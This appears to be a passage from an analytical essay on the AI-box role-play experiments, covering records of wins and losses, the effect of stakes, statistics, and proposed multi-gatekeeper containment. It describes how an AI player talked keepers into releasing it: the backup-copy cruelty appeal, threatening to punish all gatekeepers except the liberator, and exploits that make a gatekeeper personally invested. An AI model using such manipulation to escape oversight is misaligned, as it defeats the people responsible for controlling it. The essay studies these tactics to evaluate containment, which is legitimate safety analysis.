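An AI player may also have beaten a gatekeeper from outside LessWrong, which would count against the theory about LessWrong. Tuxedage had at first described the SoundLogic game as the first recorded win by anyone except Yudkowsky, and asked readers for counterexamples. One reader linked to an earlier game and hinted that he might have been its AI player. He said that the game used the Yudkowsky rules and that the AI player had won despite being overconfident. Tuxedage, who had searched hard without finding this game, thanked him and corrected the post.

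The other counterexample is a much larger series of games that a reader half remembered, in which the gatekeepers probably all came from outside LessWrong. As he recalled, everyone released the AI except a fundamentalist Christian woman, who refused to let it out, or to discuss it past a certain point, because she considered the field of artificial intelligence immoral. He warned that his memory was extremely fallible and that the AI player might have made it all up. Somebody then found the probable source, a July 2002 post on SL4, a mailing list about advanced future technology. The AI player was Justin Corwin. According to LessWrong's summary, he played 26 games with no time limit, against gatekeepers he had approached himself, and got out in many but not all of them.

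Corwin's gatekeepers had not volunteered to test themselves, as SoundLogic had, so his results are evidence about whether only unusual people lose. However, LessWrong's summary gives only his word for them, and a game without a time limit gives the AI player much more opportunity to persuade the gatekeeper. Still, if the summary is right, Corwin had probably won more games than Yudkowsky and Tuxedage combined at that point. The claim that AI wins were rare exceptions depends on leaving Corwin out, as Tuxedage's edited comment does when it lists the single game from the first correction as "the only other AI victory".

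### A box with more than one gatekeeper

Some readers accepted that Tuxedage had won fairly but objected to how the box was set up. A commenter called Unnamed went through Tuxedage's advice to AI players and proposed a defence against each tactic. If the AI tailors its arguments to one person, several people should have to agree to the release, including one who only reads the transcript and is unknown to the AI. If it argues too fast, the keepers should schedule breaks and wait before any release. Other people could each follow a single line of argument and block the release until they were satisfied. Others could look for lies and manipulation, and destroy the AI if they found any. The keepers could also question several copies of the AI that share no memory and compare the answers.

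Unnamed conceded that a superhuman AI would have advantages that Tuxedage lacked, and the replies focused on these. They suggested that such an AI might sustain the feeling of a flurry of arguments through any number of breaks, and that copies of it might work out what the others would say. Someone answered that this would be far harder than the ordinary game, because each copy would need an approach that worked whatever the others had said, against people who had read all of it. In January, another reader had pointed out a risk of using several gatekeepers, which is that the AI could set them against one another by threatening to punish all except the one who frees it.

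One critic thought planning how to contain an AI was foolish, and compared it to keeping a bear in the house to eat the food waste and then discussing how to chain it up. The critic argued that researchers should instead prove an AI is friendly before they build it. Others thought researchers should do both, just as a careful driver still wears a seatbelt.

The rules required SoundLogic to play alone. As a commenter on the January post had noted, people really had proposed security that weak, so the game fairly tested their proposals, but it didn't test what Unnamed described. On the Eclipse Phase forum, Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's comparison with real prisoners, many of whom presumably argue for their release. Very few talk their way out, because they face a system with rules and checks instead of one guard. Another user, Decivre, added that psychologists talk to prisoners all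 the time without having the keys. Arenamontanus agreed that it would help to give the keys to someone other than the person talking to the AI, but warned that a keeper without keys could still follow innocent-looking advice or build something the AI had designed.

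## The later games and what they say about the wins

Unnamed's proposals were meant to stop an AI player who could regularly beat a lone gatekeeper, but one win over SoundLogic didn't show that Tuxedage could do that. Readers sent Tuxedage more challenges than he wanted after the September post, and he accepted two to find out whether he had won by skill or luck. He lost both games and reported them on 27 September 2013 in *I played the AI Box Experiment again! (and lost both games)*.

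### The two losses

Tuxedage chose the challengers who bid the most. Each paid $300 to play, rising to $750 if Tuxedage won, and the winnings went to MIRI. The $750 is presumably the total, since his advertised price was $300 plus another $450 for a win. So $450 of each gatekeeper's money depended on the result, compared with $40 of SoundLogic's.

One of them, Alexei, had called the AI wins "weak sauce" in a comment on the September post and wondered why people found it so hard to say no. He gave Tuxedage a 2% chance of winning, while Tuxedage put his own chances at 90%. Tuxedage normally refused to play people he knew, and he and Alexei already knew each other a little, but he agreed because of the money and the prospect of an interesting opponent.

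Once he had money at stake, Alexei started to worry about the rules. The AI player supplies the facts of the setting, so Tuxedage might announce that the AI's makers had taken impossibly good care to make it safe, and Alexei thought he might then have to release it. They considered several fixes, including a story in which the gatekeeper finds the AI on a computer in the desert, but the rules became too complicated. Tuxedage finally agreed to let the gatekeeper decide the facts. If the AI argued that 150,000 people died every day it stayed in the box, Alexei could answer that in this world nobody dies.

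The game lasted 2 hours 30 minutes and ran to about 13,000 words. Alexei says he came close to losing a couple of times. Tuxedage thought his worst mistake was misreading Alexei. He knew Alexei was a utilitarian with strong feelings about friendly AI, and had expected to beat him easily. He also called the rule change a mistake, but refused to use it as an excuse because he had expected it to lower his chances only slightly. He still had tactics left when time ran out, but Alexei had to leave at once for another commitment. Tuxedage thought he might well have won with more time, and resolved to make sure future gatekeepers had at least four hours free.

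Tuxedage had more time in the other game but still lost. It lasted five hours and 17,000 words under the ordinary Tuxedage rules. This gatekeeper stayed anonymous, so Alexei read the log and confirmed that the game was real and followed the rules. The gatekeeper had put Tuxedage's chance of winning below 1%, while Tuxedage had put it at 85%. The gatekeeper thought the game would be trivial for somebody who didn't take it seriously, and he planned to keep the conversation on subjects he didn't care about. This worked for a long time, until Tuxedage used what the gatekeeper calls a "very major and creative exploit", which made him personally invested in the discussion without threatening him in real life. He says he recognised the exploit just before it was too late.

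Tuxedage had expected gatekeepers to wait passively for his arguments. This one had learned from the earlier posts that Tuxedage relied on scripts, and misled him into spending much of the game on the wrong approaches. When Tuxedage noticed, he kept the game going by baiting the gatekeeper with remarks he couldn't ignore, but the broken immersion weakened his remaining approaches. The gatekeeper had also guessed the final tactics from Tuxedage's published advice, which both players thought might have decided the game. If they were right, that is evidence against the view of readers who had doubted that a gatekeeper could learn much from past games, since Tuxedage had published only general methods and none of his arguments.

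Tuxedage was plainly overconfident. If his two forecasts had been right and the games independent, he would have had only a 1.5% chance of losing both (0.10 × 0.15). He made the 90% forecast before the rule change, but even if the change had cut his chance of winning to 50%, he would have had only a 7.5% chance of losing both. The gatekeepers' forecasts look much better. SoundLogic had given Tuxedage a 10% chance of winning, Alexei 2% and the anonymous gatekeeper less than 1%. On those figures, he had at most about a 13% chance of winning at least one of the three games, so his one win is only mildly surprising.

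### Why the winners were impressed

Both winners nevertheless became more convinced that an AI player could win. Alexei said Tuxedage had defeated his "original over-confidence", and he was now sure he would have lost under the original rules. He attributed the SoundLogic win to skill, because the other AI players he knew of had played badly or hadn't tried very hard. He had been confident that no argument would move him because he couldn't imagine one that would, and he now gave up that reasoning.

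The anonymous gatekeeper had wanted to prove that winning was trivial, and said the game had "completely and utterly refuted" that. He thought the skills needed to resist Tuxedage had little to do with most forms of intelligence, so people who play to prove how clever they are have misunderstood the task. He raised his estimate that an Oracle AI would beat him from 50% to more than 80%, and Alexei raised his from 99% to more than 99.9%. Alexei put Tuxedage's chances against an average person at 80%, and the anonymous gatekeeper put them at 90%.

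Someone who expects to win 99% of the time should learn almost nothing from winning, but both gatekeepers were surprised by how difficult the game was. Their accounts are better evidence of that difficulty than of how an average person would do, which they had not observed. Praising a beaten opponent can also make a victory look better, but the anonymous gatekeeper gained no public credit from his. Tuxedage couldn't tell whether he was good at the game and had lost because of handicaps and bad circumstances, or had won by luck and impressed his gatekeepers through "post-purchase rationalization", the tendency to decide that something was worth the money after buying it. Both gatekeepers did say that the game had been worth what they paid.

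Tuxedage was also unsure what the games proved about boxing. He thought most of his readers already considered boxing a terrible strategy. His opponents had accepted from the start that they could lose to a real AI, unlike the opponents Yudkowsky had wanted.

### Two more wins and the full record

After the losses, Tuxedage said he didn't plan to play again, and set a price of $3,000 a game plus another $3,000 for a win, hoping nobody would agree to it. He then played at least twice more and won both times.

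One of these wins was against a gatekeeper called DEA7TH. Tuxedage announced it in three short sentences under the September post, and the only detail he gave was that they played over Skype. He doesn't say whether they typed or talked. Talking would have let him use tone of voice, which the standard game excludes. The announcement seems to be a reply to a reader who had offered to play and promised to help the AI by taking an active part and giving information about their own personality. If that reader was DEA7TH, the gatekeeper was unusually cooperative. Tuxedage disclosed even less about the other win, saying only that the gatekeeper wished to remain anonymous and that the record was now three wins and three losses.

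| Gatekeeper | Rules | Riding on the result | Length | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixedNuts (Leotal) | Yudkowsky | Bragging rights | About 6 hours, second-hand | Gatekeeper |
| SoundLogic | Tuxedage | $40 | Not disclosed | AI |
| Alexei | Tuxedage, with the gatekeeper deciding the facts | $450 | 2 hours 30 minutes | Gatekeeper |
| Anonymous | Tuxedage | $450 | 5 hours | Gatekeeper |
| DEA7TH | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | AI |
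| Another anonymous player | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | AI |

The table covers only the games Tuxedage played as the AI. He also won as the gatekeeper against Fjoelsvider, so he won four of the seven games he reported in 2013. The 3–3 record rightly leaves that win out, because the AI stayed in the box.

Three wins in six games are consistent with a wide range of abilities. If Tuxedage had the same chance of winning every game, and no game affected another, the exact 95% interval for that chance is about 12% to 88%. He would win three or more of the six games less than 2.5% of the time if his chance were below that range, and three or fewer less than 2.5% of the time if it were above. For the four games he described at any length, of which he won one, the interval is from under 1% to 81%.

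Even these intervals are too simple, because conditions changed between games. Tuxedage gained experience, his opponents learned from his posts, and the rules changed twice. The gatekeepers were volunteers, and for two of the games Tuxedage chose among them by how much they bid. Curious volunteers may be easier to persuade than a professional guard, or people confident enough to bid hundreds of dollars may be harder. No calculation on six games can settle which. If we believe his reports of the last two games, the record does rule out both the claim that Tuxedage could never win and the claim that he nearly always did.

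### Whether money protects the gatekeeper

After the two losses, one reader remarked that the AI's chances seemed to fall to zero whenever a nontrivial sum was at stake. The gatekeeper who had released Yudkowsky in one of his three games for large sums had already made a similar argument. He said he had intended not to care about the money in that game because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He thought Yudkowsky couldn't beat anyone who had a meaningful motive outside the story, whether money or status, to win, and that beating him had made Yudkowsky overconfident about the next two opponents.

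A bet plausibly makes a gatekeeper harder to persuade. An argument inside the story can convince him that releasing the AI would be best for the fictional world, and if he has nothing else to lose, he may as well release it. With a bet, he still has a reason to refuse, however good the argument. A commenter concluded from this that a game without stakes is the most realistic kind, as long as the gatekeeper can really imagine himself in the situation. Someone objected that the stakes with a real AI would be enormous. The gatekeeper who had lost to Yudkowsky agreed, but pointed out that the stakes would also include reasons to release the AI, since a real one could offer real benefits.

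The results lean towards his argument. In the games by Yudkowsky and Tuxedage with known sums, the AI won all three played for $40 or less and one of the five played for more. If money made no difference and the four wins were spread at random among these eight games, the AI would win all three low-stakes games about 7% of the time. But MixedNuts held out with only bragging rights at stake. If that game counts as low-stakes, a pattern at least this favourable to the argument would occur by chance about 17% of the time. A supporter could reply that bragging rights are a form of status and so count as an outside motive.

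That reply shows how hard the argument is to test. Its author lost a game with a large sum at stake and says he lost because he didn't care about the money. If we infer that a gatekeeper was indifferent because he gave in, no win by an AI player can count against the argument. To test it, somebody would have to measure before the game how much the gatekeeper cared.

The comparison between SoundLogic and the two gatekeepers who won is weaker still, because so much else changed along with the money:

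- Alexei controlled the facts of the story and left as soon as time was up.
- He knew Tuxedage, whereas SoundLogic had been a stranger. He also had a week and a half to prepare, and had researched earlier games.
- The anonymous gatekeeper deceived Tuxedage, and had read how Tuxedage beat SoundLogic.
- SoundLogic mainly wanted to see how he would react. Alexei was curious too, but expected an easy win, and the anonymous gatekeeper wanted to prove that the game was trivial.

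The $450 may not have been much of a loss, either. A reader pointed out that someone who already donates to MIRI can play almost for free by counting a loss as part of his usual donation. The two undisclosed wins could be better evidence. If either gatekeeper paid the new price, Tuxedage won a game with $3,000 at stake, but he never said what they paid.

Another commenter thought the argument about money missed the point, since a box is only as secure as its weakest part. If an AI has a 1% chance of talking its keeper into disabling the other safeguards, no number of those safeguards can make the box more than 99% secure. Over a hundred independent conversations, a 1% chance of release in each becomes about a 63% chance of at least one release. On this view, it matters little whether outside stakes reduce the AI's success rate from one game in two to one in ten.

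The gatekeeper who had lost to Yudkowsky answered that designers can make an escape attempt less likely. A prisoner with a 1% chance of escaping and a death sentence for failing will usually stay put, and designers might build an AI that doesn't take such gambles. His critic replied that people do attempt escapes at those odds when their other options are bad enough, and gave a North Korean prison camp as an example. The gatekeeper answered that then "you try to make the 99% option fairly good". The critic is right about any box whose keeper can switch off all the other safeguards. Where the keeper lacks that power, persuading him is only one step in an escape, so the chance of escape can be below 1%.

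### Two later games, one with a log

In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, pinkgothic (2015) reported winning as the AI under the Tuxedage rules, two years after Tuxedage's games, and published the log. The log has a gap because pinkgothic forgot to record the game and the gatekeeper's computer restarted partway through. The two players reconstructed the missing part from memory soon afterwards.

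The gatekeeper, Tarwedge, often role-played with pinkgothic online. He put pinkgothic's chance of winning at 0%. Pinkgothic also expected to lose, and played from inside a closet to get into the part. For about two hours Tarwedge controlled the conversation with questions. The argument that eventually worked began with the claim that confining a thinking being with almost no senses is cruel and would gradually damage its mind. Its makers could avoid the damage by restarting it from a backup. The AI then realises that they may already have done so, perhaps many times, and begs the gatekeeper to say that it is the first copy. Tarwedge lost track of his reasons for refusing and let it out.

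Tarwedge let the AI out after 2 hours 32 minutes, two minutes past the agreed limit, so he could have won by noticing that time was up. Afterwards he raised his estimate of the chance that an Oracle AI would beat him from 25% to 90%. A colleague of pinkgothic's checked the session and counted it as a valid win, but worried about the players' prior agreement that the gatekeeper led a project with competent engineers. She thought this might have made Tarwedge trust the AI a little more, though probably not enough to decide the game.

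Yudkowsky had feared that readers of a log would say it wouldn't have worked on them. One reader did say so, but in the same comment called the log very convincing evidence that somebody would release a boxed AI as soon as people accepted that it was sentient. Another had thought it unlikely that a sane person of average intelligence would let an AI out, and now thought it very likely. A third still couldn't quite believe the result, but accepted that this game was real, though he didn't accept that the unpublished ones were. A handful of comments from LessWrong readers is weak evidence about the wider public, but in the one case where readers could see how an AI player had won by argument, the log seems to have persuaded more of them than it reassured. Yudkowsky himself didn't oppose publication, as pinkgothic learned by writing to him.

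*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a 2024 game between Datawitch, the gatekeeper, and Ra, the AI player. Datawitch had thought losing was impossible. The two lived together, so Ra knew Datawitch far better than Tuxedage had known SoundLogic, though they played from separate rooms. They played for no money because $20 meant nothing to Datawitch and Ra couldn't afford a sum that would matter. Datawitch kept the log private, partly because it contained things unsuitable for LessWrong, and thought the conversation would have gone differently without the expectation of privacy.

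Ra's and pinkgothic's wins both fit the argument about outside stakes, as neither player mentions a bet. In both games the gatekeeper could already have left with a win, which makes Tuxedage's regret about Alexei's early departure more reasonable. Extra time doesn't guarantee a win, though, since two of Tuxedage's longest games ended in losses.

Several of Datawitch's readers wanted to play for real money. One offered to stake between $10,000 and $100,000 on keeping the AI in, at ten to one, with a referee from LessWrong. An AI player would profit on average with anything better than a one-in-eleven chance of winning, so somebody as confident as Tuxedage was in September 2013 should have accepted. The reader predicted that nobody would. Another reader, who had won as gatekeeper without reporting it, wondered how many others had done the same. Selective reporting affects Tuxedage's record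 less, because he published his losses, but nobody can work out how often AI players win in general from the games people chose to report.

A controlled experiment avoids this by counting every participant. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, paid people for correct answers in a quiz. Participants were randomly assigned to answer alone or to chat with a persuader who steered them towards right or wrong answers. The persuader was either a human with a financial reason to succeed or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model changed more answers than the humans did, both to right answers and to wrong ones. People it steered wrongly scored worse than those who answered alone, even though they were paid for accuracy. The AI-box games had no random assignment or comparison group. To test the argument about stakes,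 somebody could randomly assign gatekeepers to play for nothing or for $450 against the same AI player, and publish every result. The quiz can't replace that test, because people who don't know an answer have good reason to listen to advice, while a gatekeeper knows from the start which answer will save him money.
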